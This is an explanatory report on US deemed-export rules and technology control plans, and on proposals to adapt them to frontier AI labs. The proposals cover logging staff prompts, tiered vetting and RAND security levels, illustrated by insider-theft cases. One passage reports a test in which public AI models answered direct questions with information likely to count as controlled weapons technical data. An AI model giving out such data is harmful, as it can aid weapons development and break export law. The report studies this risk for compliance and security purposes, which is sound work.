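# Technology control plans under the US deemed-export rule as a model for security at frontier AI labs

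## The deemed-export rule and what a technology control plan contains

A technology control plan is an organisation's written procedures for controlling who may access controlled technology and under what conditions, and for checking that these limits are followed. American firms and universities write such plans mainly because of the deemed-export rule, under which showing certain non-public technical information to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Chip makers, aerospace firms and research universities have worked under the rule for decades. It matters to frontier AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, because they employ many foreign nationals and keep much of their most valuable know-how unpublished. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Just Security, 2026), by lawyers at the Law Reform Institute, proposes that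 these labs adopt technology control plans. In June 2026, the Commerce Department briefly required a licence for any foreign person to use two models from the AI company Anthropic.

### Two sets of export rules

The Commerce and State Departments administer most American export controls, each under its own statute (Cremean 2025, *AI Export Controls*). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department authority over "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The Arms Export Control Act of 1976 gives the State Department authority over weapons, which its Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC) regulates under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR).

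Each set of rules has a list. The State Department keeps the US Munitions List, and BIS keeps the Commerce Control List, where every entry has a classification number. An item on neither list can still fall under the EAR. BIS labels such an item "EAR99", and it usually needs no licence.

### What counts as a deemed export

Under the deemed-export rule in BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, an export includes releasing or otherwise transferring technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States. The definition does not cover object code, the compiled form of a program that a machine runs. A foreign employee may therefore run a compiled program without causing a deemed export, but reading its source code may cause one.

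BIS defines "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce, use, install, maintain or repair an item. The information can take any form, including a blueprint, a formula, a manual, a conversation, or anything a person can learn by looking. Instructions for etching a chip are technology, while the finished chip is a commodity.

A release can happen through an inspection, visual or otherwise, that reveals technology to a foreign person, or through an oral or written exchange. Nothing has to leave the building. Boston College's *Key Definitions* gives demonstrations, oral briefings and site visits as typical cases. An inspection counts only if it reveals technology, so a visitor who walks past a closed machine has not received any, but may have if they read the whiteboard beside it.

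The same logic applies to data on a server. If a firm secures a file with end-to-end encryption that meets a federal standard, a foreign person being able to access the encrypted file is not a release. But anyone who shares the password knowing that a release will follow needs the same authorisation as they would to release the file itself.

A foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident (a green-card holder) or a protected person such as a refugee or someone with asylum. People on work or student visas are foreign persons, however long they have lived in the country.

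### Which country receives the export

Under the EAR, a release counts as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. BIS's *Deemed Export FAQs*, last updated before 2013, give the example of an Indian national who becomes a permanent resident of Britain. BIS treats a release to her as a release to Britain, even if she keeps her Indian citizenship and the conversation takes place in the United States. If a person's status is uncertain, for instance because of signs of involvement with a foreign missile or nuclear programme, BIS looks at family, professional, financial and employment links to decide which country the person has "stronger ties" to.

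The ITAR test is much wider. In the text that CustomsMobile reprints, a release of technical data is an export to every country where the person holds permanent residency or has ever held citizenship, even if they gave up that citizenship decades ago.

For example, an engineer who was born in Iran as an Iranian citizen and later became a Canadian citizen joins an American chip firm on a work visa. The firm wants to show her process technology controlled under the EAR. Her most recent citizenship is Canadian, so the firm asks whether it would need a licence to send that technology to Canada. For most entries on the Commerce Control List it would not, and she can start work. Her Iranian passport, if she still has one, does not change the answer unless something in her record raises the question of whether she has stronger ties to Iran.

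Suppose the firm also designs a chip for a guided missile, and the State Department controls the design data. Showing her that data counts as an export to both Canada and Iran. Iran is under a US arms embargo, so the firm should expect the department to refuse a license and keep her off the project. University of Pittsburgh guidance describes the State Department's test a little differently, as country of birth plus all current citizenships, but that version also counts Iran for this engineer. If she later gets a green card, she stops being a foreign person, and neither rule restricts what the firm may show her.

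### Why most research is free of the rule and a lab's secrets are not

Several exclusions spare universities from needing a licence for every seminar with foreign students. The EAR do not cover published information, which is information the public can get without restrictions on passing it on, whether from a library, an open conference or a public website. A manuscript qualifies as soon as its author sends it to a journal's editors or a foreign co-author with the intention of making it public. Patents and the content of ordinary catalogue courses are also excluded.

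The exclusion for fundamental research also covers unpublished work. BIS defines fundamental research as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which the researchers have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national-security reasons. Technology that arises during this research is exempt as long as the researchers intend to publish it. The exclusion still applies if a sponsor reviews a draft to catch its own confidential information or to protect a patent application, but not if the sponsor has a general right to block publication. The exclusion covers only what the research produces, so controlled data that a company lends to a university laboratory stays controlled.

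A commercial AI lab usually fails this test because it chooses to keep its results proprietary. Under a BIS note to the definition, results become subject to the EAR once a researcher or company decides to keep them restricted or proprietary. A training method that a university group intends to publish falls outside the EAR from the day it is discovered, but the same method is subject to the EAR if a lab keeps it to itself for competitive reasons.

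Being subject to the EAR does not by itself mean that a method needs a licence. That depends on whether an entry on the Commerce Control List covers the method and on the recipient's nationality. Cremean describes the existing controls on AI software as narrow, aimed only at niche systems whose developers keep the model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) private.

### When an employer needs a licence, and how it gets one

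BIS's *General Prohibitions* allows a transaction without a licence unless the regulations require one. An employer therefore first checks whether the information is subject to the EAR. If it is, the employer finds its classification number, identifies the employee's country under the test above, and checks whether exporting that technology to that country would need a licence. If it would, the employer looks for an exception. The eCFR's *§ 740.13 Technology and software—unrestricted (TSU)* sets out one for releases by American universities to their genuine full-time employees. Others cover nationals of partner countries, but Just Security points out that no comparable exception covers nationals of China.

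A person's ties to a foreign organisation can matter as well as their nationality. One of the FAQs describes an Indian national on sabbatical from an organisation on the Entity List, the government's list of foreign organisations subject to special licence requirements. BIS treats a release to him as a release to that organisation, so it requires a licence even for technology that would not normally need one for India. The ordinary test applies to someone who has left such an organisation permanently. BIS does not forbid hiring either person, because the EAR regulates only what the employer reveals to them, not their employment.

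If no exception fits, the employer applies. BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024) allows one foreign person per application, and the agency returns any that name more. The file has these parts:

- Copies of the person's passport, visa and work authorisation.
- A letter of explanation, which identifies the technology by classification number and describes where and how the employer will release it, what the person will do with it and what the employer hopes to gain. "For research purposes" is not a sufficient description.
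- A résumé covering education, jobs, research, publications and military service, with every gap explained.
- The technology control plan, which must show how the employer will keep the technology from foreign persons whom the licence does not cover.

BIS's stated policy is to approve an application if it sees no unacceptable risk of diversion to unauthorised uses or users and the applicant accepts the licence conditions. Under the three standard conditions, the employer must report once a year on the foreign person's immigration and employment status. The foreign person must certify in writing that they understand the terms and will not pass the technology on without first getting any authorisation the EAR requires. The employer must set up compliance procedures, if it has none, and give BIS a copy on request. The licence lapses if the person's visa or work authorisation lapses. Until BIS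 decides, the employer must keep the person away from the controlled work.

Many employers first encounter the rule on an immigration form. Companies sponsor many foreign staff using USCIS's *Petition for a Nonimmigrant Worker* (2026). In Part 6, the employer certifies that it has reviewed the EAR and the ITAR. It then ticks a box to state either that it needs no licence for what it will show the worker, or that it needs one and will prevent access until it has the licence. The employer signs the petition under penalty of perjury. According to a fact sheet from BIS and DDTC, the certification became mandatory on 20 February 2011.

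The certification requirement applies only to four visa classes, the H-1B, H-1B1, L-1 and O-1A. The Iranian-born engineer could well come on a TN visa, the class for Canadian and Mexican professionals. Her employer would then not have to certify anything, but its duties under the two sets of export rules would be the same.

### The six elements of a plan

BIS looks for six things in a plan, which it lists without further detail: management commitment, a physical security plan, an information security plan, personnel screening, training, and self-evaluation. The University of Arizona's *Technology Control Plan (TCP)* (2025), a template that the university's export-control office adapts to each project, shows more clearly what these mean in practice.

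Management commitment is the shortest part. Arizona states that complying with the export rules is university policy, makes its export-control office responsible for every plan, and has a named "responsible party" sign each one. Everyone else on the project also signs, acknowledging that they could be personally liable for an unlawful disclosure.

Letting a foreign person see controlled information, even briefly, can count as an export, so the plan includes physical rules. Whenever such information is visible, staff close the door and post a sign reading "Export Control Restricted: Unauthorized Non-U.S. Persons Not Permitted". They keep papers and drives in locked drawers. If a project shares a room with foreign colleagues who lack authorisation, the team books times when those colleagues stay out. Staff confirm that visitors are US persons, check their names against government lists, log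 their visits and escort them.

For information security, Arizona requires controlled data to be encrypted in storage and in transit, with passwords sent separately. People who work from home must use the university's private network and be alone in the room when they review the data. They must also report any non-US persons who live in or often visit the home, such as a foreign flatmate or spouse. On video calls they may not record or turn on AI features, presumably because an automatic note-taker would make a copy outside the university's control.

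Personnel screening is limited by comparison. University of Arizona staff check everyone who will have access against the government's restricted-party lists. This identifies people the government has already named, but does not cover debts, foreign pressure or conduct. Tennessee Tech's *Technology Control Plan Template* goes somewhat further, with spaces to describe background checks, such as criminal record checks, and the screening of contractors and agency staff.

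Training at Arizona consists of a course and a briefing before work starts, then a refresher every two years. Under the Tennessee Tech template, foreign employees learn the limits of their own access, and American employees learn how to work in a controlled area.

For self-evaluation, Arizona's export-control office audits each plan every year, and project staff do their own inspections between audits using a 35-item checklist. The items include whether the door is locked, whether the desk is clear, whether anyone outside the plan is in the area, and whether anyone knows of an export that has already happened. Staff who find a possible violation remove the access of the person involved and report the incident.

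### Whether the law requires a plan

The EAR requires employers to avoid releasing controlled technology without authorisation, but it largely leaves them to decide how and imposes no general duty to have a technology control plan. An employer must write a plan when it applies for a deemed-export licence, because BIS lists the plan among the required documents and then makes compliance procedures a standard condition of approval. The regulations themselves mention a "technology security or clearance plan" only as part of one route by which organisations outside the United States can share American technology with staff from third countries.

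A separate, stricter regime covers companies that hold clearances for classified work. Some of these companies have foreign owners and operate under special agreements that limit those owners' influence. According to the U.S. Army's *Technology Control Plan* page, the government's industrial-security manual requires a plan from these foreign-owned companies that covers both classified and export-controlled information, and the Pentagon must approve it. The page also says that the manual calls for a plan when cleared contractors hire foreign nationals, and that the Defense Security Service, which approved the plans for the Pentagon, reserved the right to require one in other situations at its sole discretion.

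For an organisation that does no classified work and neither holds nor is seeking a deemed-export licence, a technology control plan is generally good practice, and the organisation decides for itself when it needs one. According to Stony Brook University's *Technology Control Plans* page, for example, the need for a plan depends on the activity, the classification of the technology, the people involved and any licence. Neither the EAR nor the industrial-security manual obliges an AI lab to write a plan if it has not applied for a licence and holds no clearance for classified work, though writing one would be prudent if its foreign staff could come across controlled technology. A lab that holds a clearance and employs foreign nationals may well have to write one.

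## How these plans have worked in firms and universities

Government reviewers examined the deemed-export rule repeatedly between 2000 and 2011 and found much the same thing each time. BIS rejected very few licence applications, attached security conditions to nearly every licence, and seldom checked whether employers met them. The reviewers focused on licences, so there is little evidence about the plans themselves. Employers can also be too strict, because American law limits what they may demand of new hires on export-control grounds.

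### How many licences employers seek and get

In fiscal year 2001 BIS approved 822 deemed-export applications and rejected 3, according to *Export Controls* (2002), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency (now called the Government Accountability Office). BIS can also return an application without deciding it, so the rejection count may not include every unsuccessful application. Chinese nationals accounted for 73% of the approvals. About 90% of the licences covered electronics, computers, or telecommunications and information security.

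Two years later BIS processed about 846 deemed-export applications, or 7% of its caseload, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Deemed Export Controls May Not Stop the Transfer of Sensitive Technology* (2004). The inspectors also found that BIS had approved 78 of 107 applications for Iranian and Iraqi nationals since fiscal year 2000, despite a general policy of denying exports to both countries. BIS relied on a 1997 legal opinion that the statutes restricting exports to Iran and Iraq did not cover releases to their nationals in the United States unless the employer knew the technology would go on to those countries. The inspectors thought this defeated the purpose of the deemed-export rule.

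GAO's *Export Controls* (2011) compared licences with visas. From fiscal year 2004 to 2009 the government approved about 1.05 million skilled-worker visas in high-technology fields for nationals of 13 "countries of concern". BIS licensed releases to about 3,200 people from the same countries. One country accounted for 78% of the visas but only 444 of the licensed people. These gaps are weak evidence of unlicensed releases, since many of the jobs involved no controlled technology and a licence exception covered nationals of three of the countries. GAO recommended that the Commerce Department find out how many of the visa holders should have had licences.

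Current figures are less detailed. The *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reports a caseload of about 30,500 applications of all kinds in calendar year 2025 and an average processing time of 62 days. It gives no separate count, approval rate or processing time for deemed exports, and no share for Chinese nationals. The closest recent approval rate also covers all licences. BIS approved 85% of nearly 38,000 applications in fiscal year 2023, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*.

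Whether 62 days is slow is disputed. A July 2026 letter to BIS, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), contrasts it with an average of 38 days in 2023 and cites reports that BIS was holding some routine applications indefinitely. BIS replies in its annual report that the average was 60 days in 2024, that the statutory benchmark is 90 days, and that a 43-day government shutdown slowed reviews in 2025. An employer hiring someone who needs a licence should probably plan for at least two months in which that person cannot take part in the controlled work.

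### Who fails to apply, and who applies needlessly

Licence counts leave out employers that should have applied but did not. The Inspector General's office described one defence contractor, a developer of sensors for a missile system, that let a South African national work on two contracts involving controlled technology. The firm had relied on its contracts to identify export restrictions, but one mentioned none and the other cited only the law on weapons exports, so the firm never sought a licence from BIS. The inspectors found that such contractors knew how to protect classified information but knew much less about export-controlled unclassified information.

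Confusion also produced needless license applications. BIS controlled technology for the "use" of certain equipment, and defined use as operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing. The inspectors wanted information about any one of these to count as "use" technology. In 2006 BIS settled on the narrower reading, that the information must cover all six. A foreign researcher who learns how to operate a controlled machine, but not how to overhaul it, has not received "use" technology.

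Even BIS struggled to apply this definition. After seeking its advice, the National Institutes of Health applied for 37 licences for foreign scientists in its new high-security laboratories. BIS took 17 months to process the applications, approving 28 and returning 9. An official then told the institutes orally that they had not needed to apply, although the definition had not changed. GAO reported that BIS had meanwhile asked the institutes to explain why foreign scientists had been in the laboratories without licences. If a federal research agency could not get a consistent answer about laboratory equipment, a private employer with less familiar technology may find classification the hardest part of its plan.

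### Whether anyone checks the plans

BIS approved most applications, so protection depended on the conditions it attached to the licences. Standard conditions barred the foreign employee from, for example, using high-performance computers unmonitored or accessing technical data on advanced microprocessors. Defense Department officials told GAO that without such conditions they would have recommended rejecting many of the applications.

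BIS did little beyond checking that employers had submitted their compliance procedures. Its field staff said they rarely visited firms to verify compliance, and the firms confirmed this. Officials explained that they had more urgent work and that the licensing system relied on firms to be honest. They also said enforcement staff lacked the training to tell whether a chip's features were smaller than a licence allowed, and could not monitor what a firm's employees said to each other. More inspectors would not solve the last problem, because auditors can test locks and access logs but cannot inspect a past conversation.

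The only direct review of technology control plans took place in the summer of 2003, when BIS managers met two large licence holders to discuss theirs. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, the managers asked how the firms carried out their plans but did not test whether the plans worked, so they could not tell whether the firms were complying. The inspectors recommended site visits to compare each plan with actual practice. BIS started a monitoring programme in fiscal year 2006 and dropped it after fiscal year 2007, citing competing priorities and tight budgets.

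A later Inspector General's report found the same gap. *BIS Can Better Minimize Risk of Unauthorized Releases to China, Report Says*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, explains that when BIS tightened its controls on advanced chips in October 2022, it exempted certain deemed exports, so American companies could share some advanced-computing and chipmaking technology with Chinese nationals in the United States without a licence. BIS and other agencies reasoned that a licence requirement could harm American innovation, and that companies already had strong reasons to guard their secrets. The inspectors accepted the exemption but objected that BIS had no programme to assess whether the companies' internal controls worked, although it was now relying on them.

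The most relevant precedent for AI labs, the internal controls at chip firms, is largely untested. Chip firms have run these controls for years, and some may be excellent, but the government has published no audit that would show it.

### Penalties, and what the cases reveal

From fiscal year 2004 to 2009, BIS fined 14 companies a total of about $2.3 million for letting foreign nationals access controlled technology without authorisation. The average fine was roughly $164,000 and the largest was $560,000. In criminal cases, BIS suspended the export privileges of one company and two individuals for 20 years. GAO did not name the firms or describe their plans.

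BIS's 2014 settlement with Intevac, a Californian maker of equipment for producing hard disks, is more informative. BIS alleged that the company gave a Russian employee access to controlled technology without a licence, and that his access continued after the company realised he needed one and applied for it. Intevac paid $115,000 to settle this and related charges. By BIS's account, Intevac had identified the right employee and the right technology, but it lacked an effective way to shut him out while the application was pending.

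In the best-known university case, project leader John Reece Roth, a plasma physicist at the University of Tennessee, gave a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student access to ITAR-controlled data from an Air Force drone project. The university's export-control officer warned him about the restrictions, but he still took project material on a trip to China. A jury convicted him in 2008, and a judge later sentenced him to four years in prison. A plan that relies on the senior researcher to enforce it offers little protection when that researcher decides the rules do not apply.

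The maximum penalties are far higher than most of these sums. *Foreign Talent, Domestic Risk* (Upadhyay, 2026) puts the civil maximum per violation at about $374,000 under the EAR, or more for large transactions, and at over $1.2 million under the ITAR. Wilful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison. Boeing agreed to pay $51 million over unauthorised transfers of defence data to foreign persons and other ITAR violations. But cases against employers over releases to their own foreign staff seem to be a small part of BIS's work. BIS completed 53 administrative enforcement actions in fiscal year 2025, and its annual report describes none of them as a release to a foreign employee inside the United States.

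Few penalties could mean that employers comply or that violations go undetected. The number of overseas visa applications BIS screened for likely violations fell from about 54,000 in fiscal year 2001 to 150 in fiscal year 2009, and the number of cases it referred to field offices fell from 160 to 1. BIS told GAO that working from intelligence leads produced better investigations, but provided no documents to support this.

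None of the reviewers estimated how many thefts the controls prevented. That would have required knowing what foreign staff would have taken without the controls, and how much employers would have protected anyway for commercial reasons. GAO's *Export Controls* report on universities cites an intelligence assessment that foreign access to sensitive technology had imposed a "significant but unquantifiable" cost. The official reviews therefore provide good evidence about paperwork, delay and weak supervision, but almost none about security benefits.

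### The 2007 proposal to protect less, but better

Industry and universities complained instead that the rule covered too much. The Commerce Department set up the Deemed Export Advisory Committee, a group of executives, academics and former officials led by Norman Augustine, the former head of Lockheed Martin. In *The Deemed Export Rule in the Era of Globalization* (2007), the committee concluded that the regime no longer served its purpose and that the government should replace it.

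The committee argued that research had spread around the world, and that if much of the best work happens abroad, a country that isolates its own researchers loses access to more knowledge than it protects. It therefore wanted "high walls" around the few technologies with serious military uses and far fewer restrictions on everything else. It also noted that the United States was the only member of the multilateral export-control groups that required licenses for deemed exports. Other countries relied mainly on visa checks, intelligence and intellectual-property law, so American firms carried a burden their competitors did not.

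The committee's proposals would have made some parts of the system stricter. The committee wanted to look at a person's wider history and ties, whereas BIS looked mainly at their latest citizenship or residency. In return, organisations that qualified as "trusted entities" would get faster treatment. Twelve business groups, including the NFTC (2008), a trade association, questioned whether the recommendations were practical. BIS reviewed the proposals but kept the licensing regime, and in 2011 GAO still described most of the weaknesses it had found in 2002.

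The committee's principle is easier to apply inside one firm than across the economy. A company can choose a few secrets and guard them closely without waiting for BIS to shorten its control list.

### When export checks become hiring discrimination

A provision of immigration law, 8 USC 1324b, limits an employer's ability to respond to the deemed-export rule by hiring only citizens or questioning everyone with a foreign background. It forbids employers with four or more staff to discriminate by citizenship status when they hire, fire or recruit, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires them to. It protects US citizens, refugees, people with asylum and most permanent residents.

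The export rules seldom trigger that exception. Both the EAR and the ITAR exclude from their definition of "foreign person" everyone on this same statute's list of protected people, as well as all other permanent residents. An employer therefore needs no deemed-export licence for anyone the citizenship-status ban protects, and cannot cite the deemed-export rule as a reason to turn them away.

General Motors had this problem with its checks on new hires. Every US employer must complete Form I-9 to confirm that a new employee may work in the country, and the employee chooses which of the acceptable documents to show. The Justice Department found that General Motors had combined this step with its export-compliance assessment and, as a result, had demanded specific and unnecessary documents from non-citizens. The company required permanent residents to show an unexpired foreign passport as a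 condition of employment.

Export law did not justify the demand, because a permanent resident's nationality does not affect what the firm may show her. In the April 2023 settlement, General Motors agreed to pay a $365,000 civil penalty, separate the two processes and train its staff. Without adjusting for inflation, the penalty was more than twice the average deemed-export fine GAO reported for 2004 to 2009.

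The department issued a fact sheet for employers at the same time. It mainly advised them not to reserve jobs for US citizens because of the export rules, and to keep export assessments separate from the I-9 process. A firm can follow this advice by asking everyone who will work with controlled technology whether they are a US citizen, a permanent resident, a refugee or a person granted asylum. Only those who answer no need to give their nationality, which the firm uses to work out whether it needs a licence.

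Upadhyay advises employers to integrate their immigration and export reviews. Lawyers who complete the export certification on a visa petition need to know what the worker will see. This advice is compatible with keeping export reviews separate from Form I-9, which is required for every new hire and has nothing to do with export control.

Visa holders generally fall outside the ban on citizenship-status discrimination, but separate laws against national-origin discrimination protect them. A plan that restricts access by birthplace is even riskier, because it would also affect naturalised citizens and green-card holders. Employers must follow the statute even if the Justice Department revises or withdraws its 2023 fact sheet. The department can do so at any time, so an employer writing a plan in 2026 should confirm that the fact sheet is current.

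## The proposal to use these plans in AI labs, and what they would protect

In articles from December 2025 and July 2026, Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel of the Law Reform Institute argue that frontier AI labs should adopt technology control plans. They begin with model outputs, because an engineer who never opens a controlled file may still receive ITAR-controlled information by asking an unreleased model about a missile component. If the engineer is a foreign person, the lab may have exported that information.

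### How a model's answer can become an export

The ITAR and the EAR both define controlled information by its content. Under the ITAR, technical data is information needed to design, develop, produce or operate a defence article, whether an engineer or a model wrote it. The EAR's definition of technology works the same way, as Khawam and Schnabel explain in Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*. Querying a model doesn't reveal its source code or weights, so only the text it returns could be an export.

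Khawam and Schnabel accept that many outputs escape control because models learn largely from public text and the rules exempt public information. But a model can also combine scattered facts into guidance that no single source contains. The ITAR exempts only information released through listed channels, such as libraries and bookshops, so a fact from a website may be exempt under the EAR and still controlled under the ITAR. Khawam and Schnabel add that answering one user does not count as publication.

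This reading is plausible, but when they wrote in 2025, neither BIS nor the State Department had issued authoritative guidance on it. The reading is also hard to apply, because someone has to work out whether an answer has already been published, and classifying technical information can take an expert hours.

The institute worked with an ITAR expert who had done classification analyses for the State Department. It asked public models from four leading US developers questions covering several categories of the Munitions List. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled technical data in at least one category.

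The testers asked directly and did not try to get around the models' safeguards, so a determined user could probably have extracted more. But nobody built anything from the answers to see if they were accurate, and the test was a proof of concept that did not measure how often models give such answers. The institute also kept the categories secret to avoid helping people evade the rules, so outsiders cannot repeat the test. The test did not cover internal models, which may be more capable than public ones and lack some of their safeguards.

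### Logging and three levels of vetting

Most of the adapted plan consists of familiar measures such as locked rooms, training, audits and limits on digital access. The main technical change, which Khawam and Schnabel propose in Just Security, is to log staff prompts to internal models and the models' outputs. A chip firm records who opened which file, but a model can generate controlled information that was never in a file. These logs would deter misuse, help to detect it, and give the lab a record if it later has to disclose a violation to the government.

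The logs would contain controlled information and research secrets, so the lab would have to restrict who can read them. It would also need a way to search them, since a large lab's staff may send far more prompts than a compliance team could read.

The second change is to match vetting to the harm a person's access could cause, as the government does for its own positions. Khawam and Schnabel describe three levels of vetting and expect most employees to need only the lightest, but that depends on how freely a lab shares its unreleased models. The table applies these levels to two imaginary labs with 1,000 staff each, and all the staff numbers are invented.

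| Access | Check | Lab that restricts unreleased models | Lab that opens them to all technical staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither of the kinds below | Immigration status and government lists | 780 | 400 |
| Queries unreleased models, or tests models for weapons or cyberattack risks | Review of "substantive contacts" | 190 | 570 |
| Could move raw model weights or disable safeguards | Clearance-style review, repeated over time | 30 | 30 |

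The first lab has to look closely at 220 people and the second at 600. A lab could therefore do much less vetting by first determining who needs access to the unreleased model.

The contacts review comes from section 126.18 of the ITAR, under which nationality alone does not bar someone from defence data. The reviewer asks about regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, business or financial ties there, and other conduct that suggests a risk of diversion. Section 126.18 covers staff of foreign organisations that receive American defence data, so a US lab could use its questions but could not rely on it as an exemption.

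For the most sensitive roles, Khawam and Schnabel suggest adapting SEAD-4, the government's guidelines for deciding who may hold a security clearance. The factors include foreign influence, foreign preference and financial vulnerability. The employee would fill in a detailed questionnaire, and the lab would keep checking afterwards. This goes well beyond the list checks in the University of Arizona's template.

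### California's background-check law and the offer of federal help

Most frontier labs have their headquarters in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act complicates this kind of vetting. An employer that uses an outside firm's investigative report on someone must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry in writing, get the person's written authorisation, and let them request a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organisation that works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these requirements can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence. A candidate working for a foreign intelligence service could read the report and learn what the investigators know.

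Khawam and Schnabel describe the act as applying to reports from third parties. A lab that does its own interviews may have more freedom, though other state privacy and employment rules could still apply. Some labs are already building their own expertise. OpenAI has reportedly hired from the CIA (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*).

Khawam and Schnabel propose two remedies. In the first, the government does the sensitive part of the vetting, keeps the intelligence to itself and gives the lab only a recommendation about access. This would protect sources, but an employee the government turned down might never learn why, and the lab would have little basis for disagreeing. In the second, Congress overrides only the procedural requirements of the California act and similar state laws, and only for defined sensitive roles.

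The first remedy has some official backing. President Trump signed a memorandum on AI and national security on 5 June 2026, according to CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. The memorandum, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), gives the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to secure advanced AI. These partnerships "may include" help with personnel vetting, among other things, so agencies could meet the deadline without providing that help.

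The deadline passed on 3 October. As of early December, no agency appears to have announced that it has started helping with vetting. The National Security Agency, which is to work on the partnerships through its AI Security Center, now also has a Super Intelligence Security Center. The NSA describes the latter's aims as countering vulnerabilities, working with industry and promoting good security practice, and does not mention vetting.

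Another gap is that the Commerce Department has no role in the memorandum, as Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* points out. So the agencies that might vet a lab's employee are separate from Commerce's BIS, which decides whether that employee needs a licence. Unless they coordinate, an employee could pass the vetting and still wait months for BIS's decision.

### Why weights are easier to protect than know-how

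The legal reason for a plan is to protect weapons and other controlled technology, but a lab's most valuable secrets are its model weights and its algorithmic insights, the unpublished techniques it uses to build better models. Export controls on AI software are narrow, so many of these secrets may need no licence for any country. A lab that wrote its plan only to comply with the law could therefore restrict access to its model's answers about missiles but leave its best training method unprotected.

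Model weights are easier to guard than algorithmic insights because they are large files that a lab can keep on a few central servers and off laptops. Insights spread through code, documents, chat messages and people's memories. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, points out that some of the most important insights are also short. For example, the attention mechanism behind modern language models could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

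A thief who steals a model's weights can run that model at once. Using a stolen training method still takes chips, data and skilled engineers, but the thief can apply it to every later model. Better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, so a stolen method may be worth a lot to a rival that is short of chips.

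Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts and listed 44 ways to steal insights. The experts worried most about human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion, planting a job candidate, and getting an employee to talk. They rated former employees among the threats that are feasible even for amateur attackers. BIS's six elements do not mention departures, so a lab that adopted only those six could overlook departing employees.

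The proposal to log prompts and outputs is supported by the finding that an internal coding assistant with access to the whole codebase may reveal a secret method to someone without permission to see it. Ordinary file logs might record only that the assistant opened the file, whereas prompt and output logs would record who received the answer.

The RAND researchers define five security levels, each meant to stop a stronger attacker. The first two are mostly good general practice. The higher levels each add to those below them and affect staff much more.

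| Level | Attacker it should stop | What it adds for staff |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Insiders, or about ten professionals with up to $1 million | Screening of new hires, software that looks for unusual behaviour, spot checks, no personal devices for AI research |
| 4 | About 100 specialists working for a year with up to $10 million | Reporting of relationships, strict rules on foreign travel, review of publications, searches on leaving secure areas, remote work only from approved places |
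| 5 | About 1,000 specialists working for years with up to $1 billion | Government clearance or an equivalent check, no remote work on the insights, travel restrictions, living quarters on site |

An ordinary technology control plan includes some measures from level 2 of this scale, such as training and need-to-know sharing, and some from level 3, such as clear-desk rules and screening of new hires. Khawam and Schnabel's most intensive vetting resembles what RAND expects at levels 4 and 5, but they do not propose the accompanying travel rules or limits on remote work. Their plan might stop a careless or opportunistic insider, but probably not a leading intelligence service that had made the lab a priority.

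These levels are based on expert judgement, since nobody has tested them against real thefts. The researchers also did not estimate how much harm a stolen insight would do. Their experts mostly agreed that the highest levels would slow research and damage collaboration, but disagreed about whether the protection was worth it.

The researchers mainly propose to address the insider problem through compartmentalisation, which means dividing secrets so that no employee knows them all. It works even when vetting has failed, because a planted employee can pass on only one part. But AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas, and at level 5 nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

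### What the plan could have done in two cases

A federal grand jury first indicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, in March 2024 on four counts of stealing AI trade secrets, according to *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California. Prosecutors alleged that he took proprietary information while secretly working for two technology companies based in China.

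On that account, several parts of a plan bear on the case, though not equally:

- A check against government lists would have done little, because Ding allegedly hid his other work.
- A contacts review covers business and financial ties, which makes it the most relevant form of vetting. It would have had to continue after he was hired, and he could have lied. A false answer would at least have given Google grounds to act once it learned the truth.
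- Limits on copying files, with alerts for unusual transfers, would not have depended on his honesty.
- Logs of what he asked a model would have helped only if he had used one to get the information.

The deemed-export rule might not have applied, even though Ding is a Chinese national. Whether Google needed a licence would have depended on his immigration status and on whether the Commerce Control List covered what he saw.

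The gap is clearer in the second case. In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI employee for allegedly planting a recording device at the company's headquarters. He is a Saudi national with a green card who had lived in the United States for more than a decade, according to *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies* (Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues, 2026). As a permanent resident, he could have seen any of OpenAI's technology without a deemed-export licence.

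He had also worked part-time for a venture capital fund that aims to expand the technology sector in the Middle East. A contacts review might have covered this, but it was no secret, and many honest engineers have similar ties. OpenAI would also have had to decide whether Saudi Arabia was a country that concerned it. Sweeps for recording devices and rules about where staff discuss secrets seem more useful here than any questionnaire. Researchers quoted in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) concluded more broadly that AI companies need tighter controls on what employees can access.

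### Nationality, contacts and conduct

Both cases support the objection that nationality is a poor predictor of who will steal. Citizens and permanent residents can take bribes too, and outsiders can break in without an employee's help. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought that even amateurs could exploit leaked passwords, badly configured systems and compromised open-source software. A lab that spent its whole security budget on controls on foreign staff would remain exposed to all of these threats.

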